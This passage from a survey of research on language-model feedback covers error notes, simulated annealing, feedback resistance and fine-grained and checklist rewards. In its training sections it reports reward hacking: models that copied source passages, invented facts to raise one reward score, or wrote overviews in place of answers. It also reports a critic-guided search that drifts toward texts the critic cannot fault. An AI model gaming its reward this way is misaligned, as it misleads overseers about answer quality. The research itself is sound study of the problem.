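| Detailed notes | 68.8 | 78.6 | 26.1 | 28.1 |

For these translations, the verdict alone produced 56% of the gain from detailed notes, slightly less than its share in the experiments on database queries and generated graphs. Its share was 47% for long answers and 28% for summaries. Detailed notes may have helped more there because a longer text gives the reviser more places to search. But ROUGE-L measures wording shared with a reference text, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the answers became more accurate.

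Professional annotators preferred English-to-German revisions made with detailed notes to those made with a verdict in 34% of cases, and preferred the verdict revisions in 18%. The result was closer against revisions made with a score, at 33% to 27%. In a separate test on Chinese-to-English translations, adding the location of the errors to the verdict raised MetricX by 0.7 points. Adding their type and then their severity raised it further each time.

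### Searching by simulated annealing

One revision seldom fixes everything, so Xu and colleagues also treated refinement as a search for the text with the fewest and mildest errors. They used simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse version early on in order to find a better one later. It works like this:

1. The critic lists the errors in the current text, $y$. Each major error costs 5 points and each minor one 1 point, so a text with one minor error has a score of $s(y) = -1$.
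2. The reviser uses the list to write a candidate, $c$, and the critic scores it in the same way.
3. The program accepts the candidate with probability

$p = \min\left(1, e^{\frac{s(c) - s(y)}{nT}}\right)$

4. It then lowers $T$, the "temperature", by 10% and continues with the new text, or with the old one if it rejected the candidate. The search stops after ten rounds or when the critic finds no errors.

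The researchers chose a starting temperature of 0.8 and set the constant $n$ to 4. The program always accepts a candidate that is at least as good as the current text. If the current text has one minor error and the candidate has two, the program accepts the candidate 73% of the time in the first round and 45% of the time in the tenth. If the candidate has one major error instead, the probability falls from 29% in the first round to 4% in the tenth.

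Temporarily accepting a worse translation can help when two phrases have to change together. A search that accepts only improvements would reject the first change, while one that accepts every candidate can lose a good translation. Simulated annealing, which accepts some worse candidates, beat the improvements-only search by an average of 0.5 MetricX points for Chinese to English and 0.9 for English to German. Human judges also preferred its translations to those of both alternatives.

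The method also helped when the feedback was only a verdict, so its gains are separate from those of detailed notes. But it depends heavily on the critic, because the search moves towards texts in which the critic finds no errors, even if they contain errors it missed.

### Missing information in long answers

In the LLMRefine tests, detailed notes helped most clearly with long answers, which Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) studied more closely. They asked experts in seven fields to mark errors in human and GPT-4 answers to 698 questions. The experts looked for false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant material, missing information and unhelpful references.

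Missing information was among the most common problems, so the researchers trained a Llama 2 model to label each sentence complete or incomplete and explain what is missing. In one training example, an answer about copyright and trademarks states that copyright protects content. According to the note on that sentence, the answer leaves out the broader scope of copyright, which covers creative works beyond music and lyrics. A note like this locates the error and gives part of the fix.

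For 37% of the errors in tests, the detector picked the sentence the experts had marked, and for another 24% it picked a neighbouring sentence. Without this training, the same model picked the marked sentence 24% of the time.

Another Llama 2 model then revised answers from three collections: the researchers' own HaluQuestQA, ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) and ELI5 (questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations). The table shows the percentage of answers in which TIGERScore found an error, averaged over three runs.

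| Feedback | HaluQuestQA | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answer) | 19.6 | 34.8 | 22.9 |
| "Improve" | 1.3 | 20.9 | 10.1 |
| Request for a more complete and accurate answer | 1.3 | 18.7 | 6.1 |
| Notes from the trained detector | 0.7 | 16.6 | 3.8 |
| Notes from human experts | 2.6 | – | – |

The detector's notes gave the best result in each collection. However, the HaluQuestQA test had only about 50 answers, so over three runs, 0.7% amounts to one faulty answer, 1.3% to two and 2.6% to four. These differences are too small to show that the detector's notes were better than the experts'.

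The request for a more complete and accurate answer, which Sachdeva and colleagues call "generic", already names the main weakness of these answers. Its gain over "improve" was about half as large as the detector's on ASQA and almost two-thirds as large on ELI5. Much of the detector's benefit therefore came from indicating what kind of problem to expect, which a user could do in the prompt without training a detector.

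The detector's notes also helped some revising models more than others. With Llama 3, they reduced the share of ASQA answers with errors to 10.2%, compared with 20.9% for the request for completeness and accuracy. With Mistral, the notes led by less than three points on ASQA and only 0.2 points on ELI5, and the request to "improve" did better than the request for completeness and accuracy.

TIGERScore is itself a language model trained to find errors, and Sachdeva and colleagues warn that such measures can report errors that do not exist. Human judges provide some independent evidence that the revisions helped, since they preferred the revised answers to the originals in about 84% of comparisons. But they did not compare revisions based on the detector's notes to those based on coarser feedback.

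### Short notes and long notes

*Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding more detail to feedback improves translations of sentences from the British and German parliaments. Seven open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, translated the sentences and criticised each other's work. Another model rewrote each comment in a short and a long version. Both kept the critic's score, main issue and recommendation, and differed only in supporting detail.

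In one example, the German text says heart disease kills more people than all other causes combined, but the translation has "more than any other single factor". The short note scores the translation 75 out of 100, gives the correct meaning of this phrase and another, and recommends revising both. The long note also quotes the faulty wording, explains how it changes the meaning, and praises the parts that are right.

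| Feedback | Average xCOMET score |
|---|---|
| None (original translation) | 83.46 |
| The critic's own comment | 82.13 |
| Short note | 83.30 |
| Long note | 80.67 |

Short notes beat long ones in all 42 combinations of translating model and language direction, by 2.63 points on average. They also did better on MetricX, in a smaller sample. But short notes did not clearly improve the translations. The revised versions scored slightly lower on average than the originals, although the two averages come from different samples, so the comparison is inexact. On another sample, asking the models to revise without feedback raised the score by 0.39.

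The short notes were still error-specific, since they included the main problem, usually its location, and sometimes the right wording. The experiment is therefore evidence against adding explanation and qualifications to a specific comment, but not evidence that a generic comment would do better.

Length itself may not be the problem, since it was almost unrelated to the quality of the revision within both the short notes and the long ones. The extra detail may have drawn the reviser's attention to parts that needed no change. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the short notes may have worked better because they resemble the direct instructions such models are trained on.

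The rewriting is a serious confound. When the researchers had a model rewrite the critics' comments while keeping nearly the same wording, the score fell by 1.87 points, more than the gap between the original comments and the long notes. The comparison between short and long notes is safer because both were rewritten. When critics wrote short or long comments directly, the short ones still led by 1.15 points, though the critics may then have reached different judgments.

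Other rewritten comments did as well as the short notes. Comments with labelled fields for the score, reasons and recommendation averaged 83.69, even though they kept more of the detail. But with MetricX, they did no better than the critics' own comments.

The critics were also weak. Their prompt asked only for a score, so the comments were whatever explanation the models added. When a model revised its own translation using its own comment, the average fell to 81.40. A long explanation from a poor critic can mislead in more ways than a short one. A stronger critic and reviser might benefit more from the same amount of detail.

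### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how much new information the notes give the model. Marking a wrong phrase in a single sentence helps a translation model little, because the model can reread the whole sentence. A note on a long answer can supply a missing point that the revising model would not have added without it.

An experiment with newer models shows how much new information can matter. In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write MQM-style notes on translations for an online shop, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the translations. The notes raised the COMET score for English to German by 0.08 points out of 100. A fuller rubric and stricter editing instructions raised the gain to 0.18. When Opus was also given similar sentences from the company's past translations, the gain rose to 3.54.

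This last gain comes partly from matching the company's house style, because the past translations show which terms the company prefers and COMET compares the result with the company's own translation. The gain was 1.84 on COMETKiwi, which does not make that comparison. Wang and Wu did not test a simple request to improve the translation that included the same past examples, so it is unclear how much the error notes themselves add. A second round of revision lowered the COMET score with five of the seven models, which is another case of over-refinement.

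The results also depend on the baseline. A plain request to improve every text does poorly when many of the texts are already good, as in the LLMRefine tests, and much better when all of them are known to be faulty, as in Ki and Carpuat's. Detailed notes should be compared with a verdict alone from the same critic, which only Xu and colleagues did. The notes worked better than the verdict, but by a much smaller margin than they beat the plain request on the full English-to-German collection.

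Research still lacks an experiment that gives one reviser the same good and faulty texts with each of five kinds of feedback from a reliable critic: no comment, a verdict, a short specific note, a long specific note, and the short note padded with harmless text to the length of the long one. The padded note would separate the effect of length from that of extra explanation. People who did not know which feedback had produced each revision would then judge the results.

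Parts of this comparison already exist. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a translation model trained to revise the same drafts with and without marked errors, so researchers could test one reviser under both conditions. The correction task at WMT (2025), a yearly machine translation conference, was meant to compare revisions guided by marked errors with unedited text and with a fresh translation. Adding a baseline in which the reviser receives only a bare verdict would show how much the marked errors contribute.

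## Why do models fail to act on correct feedback?

Many bad revisions result from bad feedback, but a model can also receive correct feedback and still get the answer wrong. Improving the critic does little to prevent this second kind of failure. Several recent experiments isolate it by keeping the feedback correct and measuring how different models respond to it.

### When the critic has seen the answer

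Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave a critic model, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. The critic explained what was wrong with each failed attempt, and a program masked the final answer in case the comment revealed it. The model revising its answers saw all its earlier attempts and the comments on them, and had up to ten rounds. The nine tasks included competition mathematics (AIME), hard science questions (GPQA) and the multiplication of five-digit numbers. The revising models were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning.

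Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when it received detailed comments, 26.7 points more than when it was told only whether its answer was correct. That gain is only eight of 30 problems, but the other two Llama models gained at least as much. Both conditions allowed the same number of rounds, so extra guesses can't explain the difference.

Even so, every model fell short of its target, an estimate of what an ideal reviser would have scored with the same feedback. The best models finished 15–25% below target on AIME and 3–8% below on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

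The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, sort the problems that remained unsolved. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. These are the percentages for Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning:

| Task | Good feedback, not followed | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA | 85.7 | 14.3 | 0 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 71.7 | 28.3 | 0 |
| MMLU Pro (mixed subjects) | 62.8 | 30.8 | 6.4 |

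Some of these percentages probably rest on very few problems. For instance, the GPQA figures are consistent with one case of poor feedback among seven unsolved questions. The largest class also includes models that were unable to follow the feedback, although the paper's name for it, "feedback resistance", suggests stubbornness.

Inability is a less convincing explanation for failures on multiple-choice questions. Each GPQA question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one within three revisions. But models often kept returning to one or two options. The researchers tried to prevent this by sampling 25 answers per round and discarding any that the model had already given. Scores rose but still fell short of the target. When all 25 samples repeated rejected answers, the program had to use one anyway.

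Problems that remain after ten rounds also make feedback seem to fail more often than it does. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, researchers planted mistakes in ordinary answers. Feedback raised a large model's rate of fixing them from 86.3% to 95.6%, and a small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

### Reviser or critic?

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen open models as both critics and revisers, in every pairing, on four sets of tasks. Over ten attempts, the choice of reviser explained 77–97% of the variation in how much scores improved, while the choice of critic explained 1–12%.

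That comparison overstates the role of skill at using feedback. Revisers that retried without feedback gained about half as much as they did with their best critic, and this part of the gain depends only on the reviser. Feedback from the best critic still raised a given reviser's final score by 9 to 17 points more than retrying did.

On puzzles that require learning unfamiliar rules, showing the critic the answer also raised the share solved by Google's Gemma 4 models from 19.5% to 46.3%. It made much less difference in mathematics and programming. Seeing the answer may help mainly when the critic cannot work out the error itself.

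Using feedback well is a different ability from answering well the first time. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of the much smaller Gemma 4 31B on three of the four task sets, but Gemma usually improved more and finished ahead.

### Exact reports for 19 models

Even a critic that knows the answer can write a confusing comment. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided this problem with writing tasks that a program can check completely. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the same rules decided whether the model had succeeded. Nineteen models had up to eight revisions on 480 cases in each of three families:

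- **Exact length:** write an exact number of words and include certain words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** include given words, in some cases at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- **Compositional:** write an exact number of sentences while avoiding forbidden words or keeping each sentence within a length limit.

For exact length, a report might include the draft's length (130 words), the target (120 words), an instruction to delete ten words, and a note that "harbour" is missing. For eight of the models, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the model met every constraint in its first draft and after up to eight revisions.

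| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Average after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 → 88.1 | 16.0 → 42.9 | 56.9 → 86.7 | 72.6 |
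| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 → 29.6 | 27.9 → 34.2 | 61.0 → 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

The strongest models clearly used the reports. GPT-5.6 Sol met the exact-length constraints in only 5.2% of its first drafts. Nine independent attempts at that rate would succeed in at most 38% of cases, but it reached 99.6%. It still needed several rounds, solving 32.4% of cases after one revision and 84.3% after three. Qwen3 1.7B reached only 1.5%, about what nine guesses would achieve. The paper's title therefore describes the weaker models much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which nearly solved all three families.

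Size alone did not predict success. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 20 points higher than Qwen3 32B and also had a higher average than Llama 3.1 70B, which was better at exact length but worse at the other two families. Among the standard Qwen3 models, however, the average rose steadily with size, from 17.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 56.0% at 32 billion. These models ran with their reasoning mode off and might have done better with it on.

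Some models revise worse than others even when they start from the same draft. In one experiment, pairs of models revised the same first drafts for 240 exact-length cases. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Starting from GLM's drafts, Llama succeeded in 85.4% and GLM in 8.3%. Llama did better with each of the other models' drafts than with its own, so the gap came from how the models revised, not from the quality of their first drafts.

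### From a report to an edit

The exact-length reports also make it possible to compare the change a report requests with the change a model makes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues kept each draft fixed and varied only the target, requesting that ten models add or remove between 1 and 50 words. If $d$ is the number of words by which a draft exceeds its target, and $a$ is the change in its word count, the new error is

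$d_{\text{new}} = d + a$

A correction is exact when $a = -d$. If a draft is ten words too long, a model might cut only four words, leaving it six words too long. Or it might cut 25 words, which changes the length in the right direction but leaves the draft 15 words short, further from the target than before.

The table shows how often three kinds of outcome occurred for two models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The outcomes can overlap, as in the example of cutting 25 words.

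| Model | Right direction | Error grew | Word count unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

Each model's response curve, which plots the typical change in word count against the requested change, had much the same shape on a new set of texts. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for every tested request from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

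Gemma 2 9B's typical edits were close to the request in both directions, but it succeeded in only 29.6% of exact-length cases, where a nearly correct edit still fails. The curves also predicted complete runs poorly. Using a separate curve for each model instead of one curve for all models reduced the average error in predicting its edits from 17.5 words to 15.5. For six of the nine models in this test, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

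### Violations during tool use

Word counts are an artificial test, but AI agents face similar problems when they use software tools. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks, each with about seven types of constraint. These included limits on the number of tool calls and rules for their order, their parameters, and the format of the final response. A program checked every step and returned detailed feedback on any violation.

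Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its violations. The other models all corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%. Some of this shortfall may come from violations that models could not correct, since a model that uses up its permitted rounds cannot try again.

Avoiding violations and correcting them were separate strengths. In reasoning mode, GPT-5.2 completed 18.2% of the tasks without breaking any constraint, and 24.5% when tasks with corrected violations are also counted. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 14.8% and 34.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected 52.8% of its violations but completed only 18.0% of the tasks, mainly because it broke more constraints and was worse at using the tools.

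Turning on reasoning raised the correction rate for some models and lowered it for others. Ye and colleagues suggest that long reasoning sometimes leads a model further along a wrong approach. These rates may already be out of date, because all nine models are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had near-perfect results on the writing tasks.

### Confidence

One possible cause is that models are too confident in their first answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to the same prompt and grouping those that agreed. If $p_i$ is the probability of group $i$, the semantic entropy is

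$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$

If all 50 answers agree, $H$ is 0. If two different answers are equally likely, it is about 0.69. Lower entropy means greater confidence.

Feedback corrected almost none of the initially wrong answers at the lowest entropy, and between 40% and 80% at higher entropy. But the prompt for the 50 samples already contained the wrong answer and the feedback on it. A model that repeats its mistake 50 times after receiving the feedback counts as confident, so entropy here partly measures the failure it is supposed to explain. Measuring entropy before the model received any feedback would be a better test.

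The study found little support for several other explanations. Models were no more resistant to feedback on familiar topics or on problems that needed more steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. When asked whether they understood the feedback, models answered "yes" more than 95% of the time, so asking them is not a useful check.

More direct evidence comes from experiments with Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which the Inclusive Design Research Centre summarises on its website. Once these models had chosen an answer, they became more confident in it and less willing to change it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. This may explain why models can seem resistant to correction in one experiment but easily swayed in another, such as the graph-colouring test with false error reports.

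### Copying earlier drafts

Another possible cause is anchoring, in which a model's earlier attempts make its next one more like them. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, most failed runs repeated an entire earlier draft word for word at least once (85% for exact-length, 79% for lexical and 90% for compositional constraints). About half of the failed exact-length and lexical runs, and 71% of the compositional ones, ended with three identical drafts.

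Runs with many repeated drafts seldom recovered. Among exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of later success were about 95% lower if every draft was a repeat than if none was, after adjusting for the size of the remaining error and other differences. This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, because hard cases could cause both. Models can also fail without much repetition. Granite 3.3 8B seldom repeated itself early on but succeeded in only 12.3% of exact-length cases.

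The smaller models always chose the most likely next word, which encourages repetition. But in a test on 60 cases, adding randomness made little difference to how often three of them succeeded. Allowing more revisions seldom helped either. Of 144 failed runs extended to as many as 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, and ten of those were by Llama 3.1 8B.

To test anchoring, Jiang, Liu and colleagues took exact-length runs that had begun to repeat and deleted the earlier drafts and reports from the prompt, leaving the current draft and its report. In the next round, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a new draft 42 percentage points more often, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more often. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. On some other tasks, deleting the history made repetition more likely. Earlier drafts affect what a model writes next, but removing them solves only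 a small part of the problem.

That experiment left the current draft in place, so the model could still copy its latest mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines this kind of copying in six small models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message appeared in the prompt, the models' most likely output was an exact repeat of that call in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before. Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error message. The models could sometimes use the error message, but the failed call influenced their output much more strongly.

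Feedback that improves a model's next step doesn't always improve the final result. In *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a model playing games often overlooked evidence it had already collected. A note stating the missed fact improved its next move, while advice to check did not. Over whole games, however, the average score was 19.19 with such notes and several other aids, and 18.84 without them, a difference well within the margin of error.

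### One fix that breaks another

A model can also follow the feedback but break something that was correct. Ye and colleagues saw this in CCTU, where models correcting one parameter of a tool call sometimes changed others that were already right. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracked models as they repaired code that sets up servers and networks. By the fifth round, the repairs had introduced an average of 0.94 new security problems per scenario, though this figure is rough because the worst runs tended to end early. When models undid such damage, they did so in the next round 80.4% of the time. Stopping right after a harmful repair could therefore leave in place a problem that one more round would have fixed.

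The evidence for this cause is weaker than for anchoring, because these studies observed the damage without varying its possible causes. A direct test would report the same violations to a model one at a time and all together, and count how many satisfied constraints it broke in each case. The number of constraints cannot be the whole explanation. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, models succeeded on average in 77.1% of compositional tasks, which combined several constraints, but in only 42.2% of exact-length tasks. The two kinds of task used different texts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

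### Training models to revise

If the reviser is the weak part, training it may help more than improving the critic. Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B's edits much more responsive to word-count reports, but it had a mixed effect on Qwen3 8B, which made fewer harmful edits but more edits that left the length unchanged. In translation, fine-tuning also seemed to help Llama 2 use error notes.

Other training targets revision over several turns. SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its own answers. Success at this would not show whether the model uses outside feedback better, because finding and fixing one's own errors is a different skill from following an accurate report. Two 2026 projects, by Klissarov and colleagues and by Cook and colleagues, come closer to training models to use outside feedback. According to Cupiał and colleagues,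 both projects use written feedback from a critic with knowledge of the task to help models learn from multi-turn conversations. Cupiał and colleagues tested only models without this training, so their estimate of the reviser's importance may not apply to models that have had it.

Training can also raise a model's score without improving its use of feedback, for instance by improving its first answers or unaided retries. To check for this, researchers could run the identical-draft test before and after training, giving the model the same faulty drafts, some with an exact report of the error and some with only a request to try again. If training mainly improved the use of feedback, the gap in scores between the two conditions would grow.

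## Does scoring each kind of error separately train a better model?

Training can also improve a model's first answers, so that they need less correction. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of several answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new answers. The language model then writes many answers and is trained to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model gives each answer a single score, called a holistic reward. If a long answer contains one false sentence, the holistic reward may be low, but it doesn't identify which sentence is false.

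### Three rewards for three kinds of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, replaced the holistic reward with separate scores for different error types. Their main test used the ambiguous factual questions of ASQA, together with passages that contained the necessary facts. Annotators marked the errors in answers by T5-large, a small language model, and the researchers trained a reward model for each of three types:

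| Error type | What the reward model scores | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Each sub-sentence (up to a comma or semicolon) | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable facts | Each sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | The whole answer | Any number, higher if more complete | 0.3 |

The spans differ because annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant or a sentence was false.

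The training algorithm, PPO, needs a reward for every token. With $K$ reward models, the reward for token $t$ is

$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$

Here $R_k(x, y, j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to part $j$ of the answer, and $w_k$ is its weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ is 1 at the last token of that part and 0 elsewhere, so each score is given as soon as the part is complete. The last term penalizes drifting too far from the original model, which keeps the text fluent.

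Marking errors and comparing answers each took annotators about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question, whereas writing a full answer takes about 15 minutes. Annotators compared four answers per question but marked errors in only one. However, they agreed with each other more when marking errors.

### Which sentence gets the blame?

Suppose the question is how long a marathon is and where the distance comes from, and the model answers:

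1. A marathon is 42.195 kilometres long.
2. Runners first covered this distance at the 1912 Olympics.
3. Many runners also enjoy half marathons.

Sentence 2 is false, because the distance dates from the 1908 Olympics in London. Sentence 3 is true but irrelevant, and the answer never explains where the distance comes from. If the reward models detect all three problems and the completeness score is −1, the rewards are as follows. The holistic score of −0.4 is made up for comparison.

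| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Fine-grained total | Holistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | – | +0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.3 | −0.5 | – | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The fine-grained rewards penalize sentence 2 for the false date and leave sentence 1 with a high reward. The holistic reward comes only at the end and applies to the whole answer, including the correct first sentence. PPO also trains a second model to predict later rewards, and that model may learn from many answers that false dates tend to lower the final score. GRPO, a newer algorithm that most of the later studies use, has no such model. It compares several answers to the same question and, in its usual form, gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame.

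The fine-grained rewards also have a flaw. Without the completeness penalty, which applies to the whole answer, sentence 3 would receive +0.2 for being true, even though it is irrelevant. A model could raise its total reward by adding more true but irrelevant sentences.

### Results against a holistic reward

Wu and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one with fine-grained rewards and one with a holistic reward. The first two columns give the share of sub-sentences and sentences in which the reward models found no error.

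| Training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Holistic reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-grained rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

These scores are biased towards fine-grained training, because the reward models that produced them also supplied the training signal. ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with a reference answer, hardly differed between the two methods.

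Human judgments on 200 questions are better evidence. Annotators found fewer irrelevant and false statements in the fine-grained model's answers. They judged its answers more complete than the holistic model's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred its answers overall in 61 comparisons and the holistic model's in 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the error types, because the fine-grained rewards were more accurate than the holistic one. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the holistic model picked the answer people preferred 57.2% of the time, not much better than guessing.

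A second experiment isolates the effect of location. The model had to continue a text without toxic language, so there was only one error type. Perspective API scored either the whole text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The sum of the sentence rewards differs from the holistic reward only by a constant, so the two setups differ mainly in where in the text the model is rewarded.

Average toxicity fell from 0.192 in the original model to 0.130 with the holistic reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also left the text more fluent. The same tool supplied the reward and measured the result, but it did so for both methods. Telling a model where it went wrong can therefore help in training even when there is only one kind of error.

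### Changing the weights

Separate rewards let developers choose what kind of answer they want. Wu and colleagues changed only the relevance weight and kept the other two fixed:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

A lower relevance weight produced longer answers, with more facts from the passages and more irrelevant material. This fits the marathon example, where an irrelevant but true sentence scores +0.1 at a weight of 0.4 and +0.3 at a weight of 0.2.

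Removing one reward at a time showed that each was useful partly because it stopped the model from exploiting the others. Without the relevance reward, the model learned to copy large parts of the passages. On the development set, its average answer length grew from 102 to 179 and its completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, but ROUGE fell from 44.3 to 38.5. Without the factuality reward, the model ignored the passages and gave short answers with invented facts, which earned it the highest relevance score of all.

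### Checklists as rewards

Fixed error types don't suit every question, so many researchers now use a different checklist for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 items per question, usually from a reference answer. For a question about treating severe acidosis, one item requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours. Like some checklist items used for critics, this one contains part of the answer, but here only the judge sees it.

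The researchers turned the checklist into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation, a judge checks each item separately and a formula adds up the results:

$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 otherwise. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10.

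Implicit aggregation did best overall in medicine and science. It raised scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, by up to 31% in relative terms compared with a judge that had no checklist. HealthBench resembles the training because it also grades answers with checklists. On GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, which have no checklist, the gain was at most 7%.

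Gunjal and colleagues also tried judging every answer by the same general criteria, such as whether it was concise and correct. These criteria did worse than the specific checklists because they missed what each question required.

A further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations compares several sources of help for the judge, which gave a single score in every case:

| What the judge had during training | Score after training |
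|---|---|
| No checklist or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |
| A checklist written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A checklist written without a reference answer worked about as well as the reference answer itself, and using the reference answer to write the checklist added another four points. Weighting the items by importance didn't help. In a separate test, the score was 37.2% with the importance labels and 38.8% without them. Using only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%.

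*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests checklists on ordinary requests to a chatbot. A model wrote the checklists by looking at answers of varying quality and listing the ways an answer could fail. A larger model scored pairs of answers on each item, and small programs helped with items such as word counts. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average score.

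They also used the same judge without a checklist, to give either an overall score or separate scores for four general qualities, including helpfulness and honesty. Skywork is a reward model trained on preferences.

| Source of the reward | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge, overall score | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge, four general qualities | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
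| Judge, checklist for each request | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

Scoring general qualities separately worked better than giving one overall score on these three tests, and using a specific checklist worked better still. The scales and some settings also differed, so the comparison isn't exact. On IFEval, which tests formatting and other checkable instructions, scoring the four qualities separately worked slightly worse than giving one overall score.

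The paper's title overstates its results. Skywork did clearly better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, which tests general chat, but it made the model worse at following several constraints at once. On the strict measure of FollowBench, which tests this, the original model scored 71.4, Skywork's version 69.5 and the checklist version 75.3.

The way the checklists were written also mattered. Training on checklists based on likely failures gave a FollowBench score of 75.3, compared with 72.8 for checklists taken directly from the request. The researchers suggest that the failure-based checklists gave the model more new information.

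Checklists can also reward the wrong behaviour. In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote a general overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. To prevent this, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

### Adding up items or judging the whole

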